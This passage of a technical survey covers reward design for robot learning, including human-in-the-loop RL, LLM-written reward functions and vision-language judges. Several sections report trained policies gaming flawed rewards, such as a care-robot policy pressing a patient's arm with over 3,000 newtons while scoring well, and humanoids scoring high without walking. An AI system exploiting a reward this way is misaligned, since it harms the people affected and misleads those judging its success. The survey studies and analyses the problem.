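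Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on three sparse-reward tasks for a simulated hand: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. With only 22 human demonstrations, it did better than earlier methods that had the full set of 500 recordings. Without layer normalisation, RLPD made no progress on any of the three tasks.

### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies RLPD to real robot arms and adds live human corrections. Its system, HIL-SERL, learns each task from scratch, except for an image-processing network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

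The reward comes from a success classifier, a small network that classifies camera images by whether the task is complete. To train it, a person steers the robot through the task and labels about 200 images as successes and 1,000 as failures, which takes around five minutes. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During policy training, the robot acts ten times per second while the person watches, ready to take over with a hand-held controller. The person's actions go into both the demonstration buffer and the buffer of the robot's own experience, while the robot's actions go only into the second. Corrections are frequent at first and become rare as the policy improves.

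HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per policy, except for the timing belt, which took 6. For most tasks, the researchers compared it with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections. The table gives percentage success rates over 100 trials.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into a holder | 95 | 100 | 1.25 |
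| Inserting a memory card | 29 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 41 | 100 | 2 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 2 | 100 | 6 |

HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation. Unlike a discounted reward, the cloning loss doesn't favour speed. The memory card task took 4.8 seconds with HIL-SERL and 8.3 with HG-DAgger. At that task's discount factor of 0.97 per step, success at 4.8 seconds earns nearly three times the discounted reward of success at 8.3.

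Further tests on three tasks compared different ways of using human data.

| Method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| DAPG, 200 demonstrations | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Same algorithm as HIL-SERL, no human data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same algorithm, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

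The robot learned nothing from the sparse reward alone. Adding 200 demonstrations was enough for the flipping task, but on the dashboard task they could not replace corrections, which show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. More demonstrations didn't help behavior cloning on the flipping task either, where its success rate was 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

### What the success classifier leaves unsolved

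HIL-SERL's demonstrations and corrections replaced reward shaping. The robot still needed a reward, and errors in the classifier that supplied it could reinforce the wrong behavior. The memory-card classifier was 97% accurate on test images. If it independently misclassified 3% of failed steps as successes, a failed episode of 100 steps would have a 95% chance of at least one false reward. Real errors are more likely to cluster in certain views, which a policy could learn to reach. The researchers collected extra examples of the classifier's mistakes where necessary. A person judged every attempt instead for one task, which was to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip.

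Demonstrations are ambiguous for the classifier too. If the gripper is open in every success image and closed in every failure, the classifier may learn to detect an open gripper. Whoever labels the images must therefore include failures that look like success, such as an open gripper beside a plug that is only halfway in.

The tasks were also short and tightly controlled. Most episodes lasted no more than 10 to 20 seconds, and the starting position for the memory card varied by 4 cm and 6 degrees. For the longer furniture assembly, Luo and colleagues trained three separate policies and joined them with scripted motions. They say they are uncertain whether the method would work on much longer tasks, and they did not test it in unstructured settings.

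One task takes modest human effort, but the effort adds up across tasks because training starts over for each new one. Training the 12 policies took about 24 hours of robot time in total, with a person available to correct the robot and, on some tasks, to reset the objects after each attempt.

### Learning from imperfect people

A robot that must stay close to its demonstrations also copies their faults. DAPG averaged 33% on the three comparison tasks, barely above the 31% for behaviour cloning. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the term that pulls its actions towards the demonstrated ones. HIL-SERL has no such term, so its policy can depart from the human's methods when training finds better ones.

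Corrections can also cause credit-assignment errors. Suppose the robot fumbles a plug, and the person takes over and completes the insertion. Because the recording contains a fumble followed by success, the value network may learn to assign the fumble a high value. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, especially early in training.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It learns a reference policy from successful human experience and estimates the value of that policy's actions. If the person steps in, it lowers the value of the robot's last few actions relative to the reference action, so a later rescue is less likely to inflate their estimated value. The person can also mark a state as unrecoverable.

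ReF-HIL also learns a score for how closely an action resembles what people did in similar states. The policy isn't penalised for departing from the demonstrations as long as its action scores at least 90% as high as the reference action. Below that, training pushes it back towards the reference. On five real tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations each, it reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished between 91.7% and 100%. It learned more efficiently overall than HIL-SERL on the same tasks. The limit on the policy could still hurt performance if the best action is unlike anything people did.

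### Reusable skills

HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL use demonstrations of the task the robot has to learn, while other methods look for pieces of movement that can be useful in many tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and several of its successors, including some that fine-tune VLAs, for applying reinforcement learning to the whole task without separating its stages.

Meng, Yao and colleagues, in *Robotic Long-Horizon Manipulation with Bayesian Non-parametric Skill Priors*, extract skills from recordings that have no reward labels. One network compresses each short sequence of actions into a code $z$, and another turns the code and the current state back into actions. The method, HELIOS, groups the codes into clusters. It adds a cluster when the existing ones describe some data poorly and merges clusters when that improves the fit, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many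 skills there are. A third network learns the skill prior $p(z \mid s)$, the probability of each code in a given state.

When the robot learns a new task, its policy chooses codes instead of single actions, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde r_t - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde r_t$ is the total reward earned while the skill runs. The second term measures how much the policy's choices differ from the skill prior, and $\omega$ sets its weight. Early exploration therefore consists of plausible movements, such as reaching for a handle when one is nearby.

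In a simulated kitchen, HELIOS learned skills from 400 remote-controlled recordings, then had to complete four subtasks in orders that the recordings did not contain. It completed more than 3.8 of the four on average. A standard algorithm without skills and a policy that chose codes without the skill prior each averaged less than 0.5. Breaking movement into skills was therefore not enough, and the robot also needed a prior over which skills suited which states. An earlier method with a single-cluster prior did much better than both, and HELIOS improved on it by 29% in the kitchen and by 8% and 27% on two other benchmarks. On a real arm, HELIOS succeeded in about 80% of trials across five household tasks, with ten trials each.

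Meng and colleagues call the reward sparse, but the robot received 1 for each subtask it completed, which makes exploration much easier, as in the drawer example. Someone still had to divide the task into subtasks and detect when each was complete. The experiments did not test whether the skills would be enough with a single reward at the end.

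## Can a language model write the reward function?

A large language model (LLM) trained on text and code can write a reward function as a short program. In simulation, these programs often train better policies than expert-written rewards do. The LLM doesn't need demonstrations, but someone or something still has to decide which of its programs is best. A policy chosen this way can score well while behaving badly.

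### One round of the loop

The method automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues found among human experts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, includes a run of one called Eureka on a Meta-World task in which an arm presses a button. A single round went as follows:

1. The LLM received a description of the task and the simulator's code, without the reward function that comes with it. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the gripper's position.
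2. The LLM wrote eight candidate reward functions in Python.
3. The system checked that each program ran. All eight did.
4. PPO trained a separate policy on each candidate for one million steps.
5. The system measured how often each policy pressed the button. The best succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.
6. The system kept the best candidate and told the LLM how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The LLM then revised the program for the next round.

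The same model wrote all eight programs from the same information, so its knowledge of the task did not guarantee a usable reward. The method works well largely because it tests several candidates. If each had a one-in-four chance of training a good policy, at least one in a batch of eight would do so about 90% of the time.

The record in step 6 helps because you can't tell from a success rate why the robot failed. If the reaching term rises during training while the pressing term stays at zero, the arm is reaching the button but not pushing it. The LLM can then change the pressing term and leave the rest alone.

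### Eureka and Text2Reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. These rewards did better than ones written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. On nine of the tasks, removing the record of individual reward terms lowered the average score by 28.6%.

PPO used settings tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could choose from 400 policies per task, produced by five searches with five rounds of 16 candidates each. It chose among them with the same metric that the researchers used for the final comparison.

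Eureka also produced a reward for spinning a pen with a simulated hand. A policy trained from scratch on this reward could not complete a single cycle. The policy learned to spin the pen only after training to turn it to random orientations, so the generated reward still needed a curriculum.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar method on 17 manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written rewards in success rate and learning speed. One generated reward for opening a door did better than the expert's partly because it left out the final stage of steadying the door. That made the task easier to learn but also changed what the robot learned to do.

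Text2Reward can also use comments from a person who has watched videos of the policy. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the LLM was first given an example of an expert reward for another task. Without the example, its first programs were worse and the comments helped less. The researchers gave the comments themselves, but without looking at the code.

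### Transfer to a real robot

A reward that works in simulation can produce a policy that fails on a physical robot. To address this, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka in *DrEureka*. They instructed the LLM to include reward terms for safe, smooth movement. They also had the LLM set up domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world.

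To set the ranges for these properties, the system first changed one property at a time to find where a policy trained with the safer reward still worked. The LLM then picked narrower ranges within those limits. The table gives the average speed of a real four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second.

| Training setup | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Eureka, without the safety instruction or randomisation | 0 |
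| DrEureka's reward, without randomisation | 1.21 |
| Reward and randomisation designed by people | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 randomisation settings | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best of the 16 | 1.83 |

The safer reward made the largest difference. Without it, the search can favour policies that strain the motors, because the extra speed may earn more reward in simulation. The tested limits also mattered. When the LLM chose ranges without them, the average speed was 0.09 metres per second, and 15 of the 16 policies produced jerky, dangerous movement.

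The researchers found the best setting only by running all 16 on the robot, so the average better indicates what a designer could expect without those tests. The gap was wider in a second experiment, with a robot hand turning a cube for up to 20 seconds. The best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.4 radians, about one and a half full turns, compared with 3.2 for the human design. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.7 radians and dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average, while the human design held it for the full 20 seconds.

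DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward to copy. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on a real ball for an average of 15 seconds while loosely strapped to a support.

### Comparing the methods

Later methods changed almost every part of the loop. REvolve keeps separate populations of reward functions and combines good ones. RF-Agent organises its attempts as a search tree. CARD, the method in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, writes one candidate per round and checks it against stored attempts before training. Each study used its own language model, simulator and training procedure, so it was hard to tell which changes helped.

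*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of the 14 methods that its benchmark, BIRD, implements in one program: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R\*. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. The 21 tasks came from four suites: Meta-World, Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies), Assistax (care robots) and HumanoidBench. Each search trained 40 policies, except that CARD trained four and ran only on Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo.

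REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods was consistently ahead of the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect from its much smaller training budget.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- using the saved policy with the highest return under the candidate's own reward, instead of the final policy
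- giving the LLM a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the LLM the last four turns of its work

The study used 95% confidence intervals, so if all 30 choices had been useless, about one would still have appeared to help by chance. Four appeared to help, so at least some of them are probably real improvements. Showing the LLM the simulator's full source code and adding advice on reward design were among the 26 choices without a clear benefit.

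The researchers then built a simple recipe, ERA-U, by starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. Its success rate on those tasks was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's (confidence interval 11 to 32). The last step changed which saved policy to use, turned off early stopping and trained more policies, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one change. ERA-S is the same recipe but ranks candidates by the benchmark's own measure instead of a VLM's judgement.

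Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. The paper is inconsistent about whether ERA-U also beat REvolve. The two recipes still ranked first and second on the tasks the researchers had not used during development.

### Diminishing returns from further rounds

Most methods improved less with each round. The researchers suggest this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

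They also tested how to divide a budget of 16 candidate reward functions in Eureka. On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, it made little difference whether the LLM wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. Writing all 16 at once did worst on three harder tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. Feedback is therefore most useful when the first attempts do not solve the task.

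Further rounds did not bring the generated rewards closer to the reference reward supplied with each benchmark. The researchers measured this with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences due to potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, but the distance for the generated rewards rose slightly over five rounds. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better policies either. A search can therefore find a reward that works well with PPO without recovering the one the benchmark's designers wrote.

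### High scores and bad behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 recorded attempts and rated whether the robot had completed the task. For most of the recordings, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the robot to do the task. The table gives the rank correlations between their ratings and the benchmark scores, where 1 means that both give the same order.

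| Suite | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 | not rated |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | too little variation |
| All suites | 0.58 | 0.47 |

These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom worked on the study. The confidence interval for completion on Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. The raters agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54).

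A low correlation can mean that the score is wrong or that the video doesn't show enough. In Assistax, the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the person. In Gym MuJoCo, the raters had to judge speed by eye.

However, one Assistax policy, meant to scratch an itch on a patient's arm, was clearly harmful. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The policy did score poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences.

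The humanoid policies had a similar problem. Of 67 trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the reference reward was flawed, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. A search that selects policies by this reward can therefore choose one that does not walk.

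### Choosing between candidates

Methods such as Eureka are called supervised because they select candidates with a task metric that someone has supplied. They can find a better training reward for that metric, but they cannot correct the metric. In BIRD, the supervised methods selected humanoid policies by the same reference reward that the backward-hopping controller could exploit. Even Meta-World's success test has a gap. It counts an attempt as successful if the goal condition holds on at least one step, so an arm that put an object on the target and then knocked it away would pass.

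*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, arguing that anyone who could write a good metric could write a good reward just as easily. That is plausible for driving, one of the paper's test tasks, but less so for placing a cube, where success is easy to test. The loop can use that test to find a dense reward that the robot can learn from.

REvolve's original version replaces the metric with people, who watch pairs of videos and choose the better one in each pair. It uses their choices to give each reward function an Elo rating, as in chess, and favours those with high ratings. This can capture preferences that people find hard to put into a formula, but someone has to watch videos in every round.

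Unsupervised methods search for a reward function without using the task metric. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026) introduces RDA, which uses a VLM to judge videos of each policy instead. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks, and the VLM scores each one and explains what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package but still passed the benchmark's test because the package reached the target.

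Under an early RDA policy, the robot leaned its torso against the package instead of using its hands. The VLM detected this, and RDA revised the reward to multiply the forward-motion term by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that the term fell to zero if either hand left the package. Over five rounds, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

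On four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka averaged 0.47, although RDA completed the tasks slightly less often. However, a second VLM assigned the instruction-following scores, and it may miss some of the same errors as the first.

In BIRD, the VLM judge's ratings of low-scoring policies were about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters' were. For high-scoring policies, the judge's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for people. The judge may therefore become less useful as policies improve. Yet ERA-U used only a VLM judge to rank candidates and still came second overall, so an imperfect judge can guide a search to high scores. Such a judge can also select a policy that looks right on camera but presses too hard.

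### The cost of testing each candidate

Every candidate that reaches the training stage needs its own policy. Xie and colleagues' policies took between half an hour and ten hours each, so training 40 of them one after another would take 20 to 400 hours. Simulators can train many at once, but the total computation is still large. In BIRD, a search on HumanoidBench took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and searches across all the suites averaged about 1.5 million language-model tokens.

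Some methods try to reject bad candidates before training. CARD checks whether a reward function ranks successful attempts above failed ones, much like the score that Muslimani and colleagues provided to human designers. BIRD tested a simpler check, which required a reward function to score an expert's attempts above random ones. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, so it saved no training time.

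Running the same search on real robots would be much slower. HIL-SERL needed 1 to 2.5 hours to train most of its policies, so 40 candidates would take 40 to 100 hours of robot time at that rate, with a person there to help. A policy trained on a poor reward could also damage the robot or the objects around it.

The generated programs also depend on data from the simulator, as most detailed hand-written rewards do. Lee and colleagues' reward for the package task reads the box's exact velocity and the contact on each hand. DrEureka avoided this problem by transferring only the finished policy, but a policy may still need object positions. When Xie and colleagues moved their cube-stacking policy to a real arm, they had to estimate the cubes' positions with a depth camera and an image-segmentation model.

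## Can a vision-language model judge a robot's progress?

A VLM can score a robot from camera images alone, without exact object positions. Some methods measure how well an image matches a sentence describing the task. Others ask a model whether the task is done or how far along it is, or train a reward model on videos of robots. All of these methods make mistakes. The most harmful mistake is scoring a failure as a success, because a policy can learn to repeat the failure.

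### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the lists similar when the text describes the image. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used this similarity as a reward in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. If $x$ is the list for the camera image and $e$ the list for the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1, the simplest version of their method, VLM-RM, is

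$$r = x \cdot e$$

A refinement adds a baseline sentence for a scene without progress, such as one that mentions only a gripper and a cube on a table. Let $d$ be the difference between the goal's list and the baseline's. The reward becomes

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert P_\alpha (x - e) \rVert^2, \qquad P_\alpha = \alpha\,\frac{d\,d^\top}{\lVert d \rVert^2} + (1-\alpha)\,I$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this equals the simple version. With $\alpha = 1$, it measures only differences along the direction from the baseline to the goal, which should reduce the influence of irrelevant details such as the colour of the table.

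Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in a lotus position, using a one-sentence description of each pose. A single image is enough to tell whether a body is in one of these poses, but not to tell whether most manipulation tasks have succeeded.

RoboCLIP, also from 2023, uses a pretrained video-language model to turn videos of a demonstration and of the robot's attempt into two lists of numbers. The reward, given at the end of the attempt, is the dot product of the two lists. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboCLIP on four simulated Meta-World tasks, and policies trained with its reward achieved no meaningful success on any of them.

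### A separate sentence for each stage

Early in a manipulation task, the scene looks little like the goal. If the goal sentence describes a gripper lifting a cube, the similarity between the image and the sentence barely changes while the gripper crosses the table. An untrained arm therefore receives a reward at every step but gets almost no guidance from it.

Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, split the task of picking up a cube into three stages, each with its own sentence. A rule chose the sentence based on the distance between the gripper and the cube.

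| Stage | Distance | What the sentence describes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | over 15 cm | an open gripper centred above the cube |
| Align | 4 to 15 cm | the gripper pinching the cube |
| Grasp | up to 4 cm | the gripper lifting the cube |

At each step, the reward was the VLM-RM score for the current sentence, averaged over six cameras. PPO trained the arm through five levels of difficulty, starting with the gripper near the cube.

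In tests from random starting positions, a policy trained with one sentence for the whole task never succeeded. With three sentences and the distance rule, the success rate was 94%, although the paper reports 84% elsewhere. Replacing the rule with a small network that learned which sentence to use raised the success rate to about 98%.

These results required more than camera images. The distance rule used the cube's exact position, and the simulator added 1 to the reward when the arm succeeded. The researchers tested only this one task, and they made the cube bright red and the table wooden because VLMs interpret raw simulator images poorly.

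The network that chooses the sentence creates a new way to hack the reward. It trains on the scores of the sentences it selects, so it could learn to pick the sentence that scores highest instead of the one that suits the situation. A penalty for departing from the distance rule limits this, and the network's choices matched the rule's 73% of the time.

### Asking how far along the task is

A more direct method gives a VLM the video and the instruction and asks whether the robot has completed the task. The answer can be a plain yes or no, which gives a sparse reward, or a probability. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability of "True":

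$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to step } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Because of the logarithm, an increase from 1% to 2% adds 0.69, as much as an increase from 50% to 100%. So the reward can respond to small early changes in the probability, including those that are only noise.

Generative Value Learning (GVL), from 2024, prompts a vision-language model to estimate what percentage of the task is complete at each frame. It shuffles the frames first because, if they were in order, the model could produce a plausible rising series of percentages without using their content.

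Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, combined such questions with a division into subgoals. Their method, VLLR, fine-tunes a pretrained policy for a simulated mobile robot that finds and picks up objects in houses:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a structured description of the house, and writes an ordered list of subgoals.
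2. A VLM receives the list and the last two camera images, and estimates progress $p_t$ between 0 and 1.
3. The reward is the amount by which $p_t$ exceeds the highest estimate so far. Moving back and forth therefore earns nothing extra.
4. The value network trains on this reward for 200,000 steps.
5. PPO then trains the policy for 20 to 50 million steps without the VLM. The reward is now 10 for success, plus a small bonus when the policy is confident in its choice of action.

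One bad estimate can distort the reward in step 3. If the VLM outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the robot receives a reward of 0.8 for the false peak and then nothing until an estimate exceeds 0.9. Yong and colleagues therefore remove any estimate that is far above the median of its neighbours. This works for isolated errors, but if the VLM misidentifies an object for many frames in a row, the wrong estimates would pass the filter.

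The table shows the success rates in per cent. The first column of results comes from an earlier method, FLaRe, which rewards only success.

| Task | Success only | With VLM | With confidence bonus | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Find an object | 85.0 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 |

The VLM alone and the bonus alone each gave most of the improvement. Adding the VLM to the bonus gained at most 1.5 points, which could be chance. The VLM had a clearer effect on efficiency. On the first task, a success score that gives less credit to slow attempts rose from 54.7 to 63.8 with the VLM alone.

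Using the VLM as a judge only at the start of training also limits the harm from its errors. A wrong estimate may misdirect early training, but the policy does not spend 50 million steps learning to maximise the VLM's score.

The confidence bonus stays in the reward and can accumulate. The robot has 20 possible actions. If it gives one of them a probability of 81% and each of the others 1%, the bonus is about 0.14 per step. Without discounting, the bonus over 72 such steps adds up to as much as the reward for finishing the task. Yong and colleagues found that a larger weight on the bonus made performance collapse.

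### Why elapsed time is a poor label

A reward model that learns from robot videos needs a progress label for every frame. The easiest label to produce is the fraction of the video that has passed, so the middle frame of a successful demonstration gets 0.5. ReWiND (2025) uses this kind of label.

Suppose one person flattens a T-shirt in 20 seconds and folds it in 40. The shirt is flat a third of the way through, so its progress label at that point is 0.33. Another person takes 80 seconds to flatten the shirt and 40 to fold it, so the same flat shirt is labelled 0.67. A model that minimises squared error will output about 0.5 for both, which matches neither label.

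Pauses and retries also get the wrong labels. If the second person stops for 12 seconds, the label rises by 0.1 while nothing moves. If the shirt slips out of the gripper, the frames after the slip get higher labels than those before it, so the model learns to score dropping the shirt as progress. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that labels for the same state of a shirt can range from 0.2 to 0.8.

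ReWiND partly corrects for this by adding rewound frames to its training videos, which gives the model examples of progress being lost. These are still imperfect examples of failure, because a shirt slipping from a gripper does not move as it would in a reversed video of someone picking it up.

### SARM, from labels to a policy

Chen and colleagues replace elapsed time with stages. Annotators watch each demonstration and mark where every stage begins and ends. They discard recordings with missing stages, and recordings with serious mistakes stay out of the reward model's training data. The researchers then calculate $\bar\alpha_k$, the average share of a demonstration that stage $k$ takes up. A frame that is a fraction $\tau$ of the way through stage $k$ gets the label

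$$y = \bar\alpha_1 + \dots + \bar\alpha_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau$$

Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening 50%, folding 30% and putting it away 10%. A frame halfway through flattening is then labeled $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, and a frame where the shirt has just been flattened is labeled 0.6, however long the flattening took. Within a stage, the label still depends on elapsed time, so a pause during flattening counts as progress.

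The reward model receives several recent images, processed by CLIP, and the robot's joint positions. One part predicts the stage, and another uses that prediction to estimate $\tau$. The training videos include rewound frames, as in ReWiND. For shirt folding, Chen and colleagues used 500 demonstrations with coarse stages and 200 with finer ones, and held back a tenth of each set for testing.

They then tested several reward models on 36 attempts by a real robot, 12 in each of three categories. The table shows how many attempts each model classified correctly. VLC is an earlier method that trains a VLM to score later frames above earlier ones.

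| Reward model | Successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| VLC | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| SARM without rewound frames | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 |

VLC classified all the successful attempts correctly but none of the others, as one would expect from a model trained to give rising scores. SARM's advantage was smaller when the robot unloaded dishes from a rack. SARM classified 30 of those 36 attempts correctly, and ReWiND classified 28.

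To train a policy, Chen and colleagues used the reward model to choose which parts of the demonstrations to imitate. For each short sequence of actions, they calculated the change in estimated progress, $\hat r = \phi(o_{t+\Delta}) - \phi(o_t)$, where $\phi$ is the reward model's output. This has the same form as an undiscounted potential-based shaping term. The change determines how much the sequence counts in the behaviour cloning loss:

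$$w = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r < 0 \\ \tilde w & \text{if } 0 \le \hat r \le \kappa \\ 1 & \text{if } \hat r > \kappa \end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a threshold, and $\tilde w$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 as $\hat r$ goes from two standard deviations below the average to two above. Average progress therefore gets a weight of 0.5, and a loss of progress gets a weight of 0.

The researchers fine-tuned the VLA π0 on 200 hours of shirt folding in this way. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it with equal weights, once on all the data and once on only the 20 hours of demonstrations that took under two minutes. The table gives successes in 12 trials.

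| Training | Fold a flat shirt | Whole task from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Fast demonstrations only | 7 | 0 |
| All data, ReWiND weights | 6 | 3 |
| All data, SARM weights | 10 | 8 |

Picking only fast demonstrations helped with folding but not with the whole task, where the robot has to judge whether the shirt is flat enough to fold. With 8 successes in 12 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 86%, but the gap between 8 successes and 0 is too large to be luck.

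The policy in this experiment could not exploit the reward model because it learned from fixed recordings, not by trying movements to see which scored highly. If the reward model overrates a clumsy movement, the policy imitates it too much, but the movement still came from a person folding a shirt. The results therefore show that SARM can sort demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence that SARM would remain accurate if a policy were trained for hours to maximize its score.

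### ARM's three labels

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the remaining dependence on time within each stage. Annotators compare two moments in a video, rather than marking stages, and label the change as progressing (+1), regressing (−1) or stagnant (0). The reward model learns to predict these labels, and a second output predicts whether the task is complete. Adding up the predicted changes gives a progress curve, which the second output sets to 1 when it predicts completion.

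The labels are faster to make. In one study, five annotators each labelled about 250 samples in eight hours, compared with 100 when marking stages. The labels are also cruder, because a small adjustment and a completed fold can both count as +1.

Mao and colleagues trained on 20 hours of towel folding, including 163 recordings in which a person corrected the robot. As in SARM, the change in progress determines how much each sequence counts, but ARM multiplies that change by the recording's length relative to the average. Without this adjustment, a recording twice as long as average would show about half as much progress per step, and useful recoveries in slow recordings would count for little.

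| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 62.1 |
| SARM labels and weights | 78.5 |
| ARM labels, SARM weights | 92.3 |
| ARM labels and weights | 99.4 |

Most of the gain over SARM came from the labels. Mao and colleagues ran SARM themselves, on a task and dataset they chose, so an independent comparison might show a smaller gain.

### How accurate are general-purpose judges?

SARM and ARM need new annotations for each task. A general-purpose judge would score any task from its instruction, and *RoboReward* measured how close current models come to doing this. Its benchmark contains 2,831 videos of 14 kinds of real robots, mostly doing short tasks. Each video has a score from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion, and a person checked every score against the video.

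The researchers measured how far, on average, 22 models' scores were from the correct ones. If all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2. The best model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.665. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, GPT-5 by 0.811 and the worst model by 1.607. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

RoboReward 8B is the open model Qwen3-VL, trained further on 45,000 scored examples. Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They paired a successful video with a different instruction, so that a video of a pepper going into a pot became a failure to clean the pot. They also cut videos short. For a smaller version of the model, training without any of these artificial failures raised the average error from 0.845 to 1.450. *Robometer* (2026) also trains a general-purpose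 reward model, but uses comparisons between attempts.

A judge's average error is a poor predictor of its error on a particular robot. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 on one part of the benchmark and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. The average also doesn't show whether scores were too high or too low. Scoring a near miss as perfect and scoring a perfect attempt as a near miss both count as errors of 1, but they affect training differently.

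The researchers also used two of the judges to fine-tune a policy on a real arm. The judge scored each attempt only at the end. The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50 | 80 |
| A person | – | 75 | 90 |

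The more accurate judge produced better policies, but it did not match a person. Accuracy and policy performance were also strongly correlated in simulation, at 0.83. In those simulated tests, policies trained with a learned progress score performed better than those trained with a learned yes-or-no judgement.

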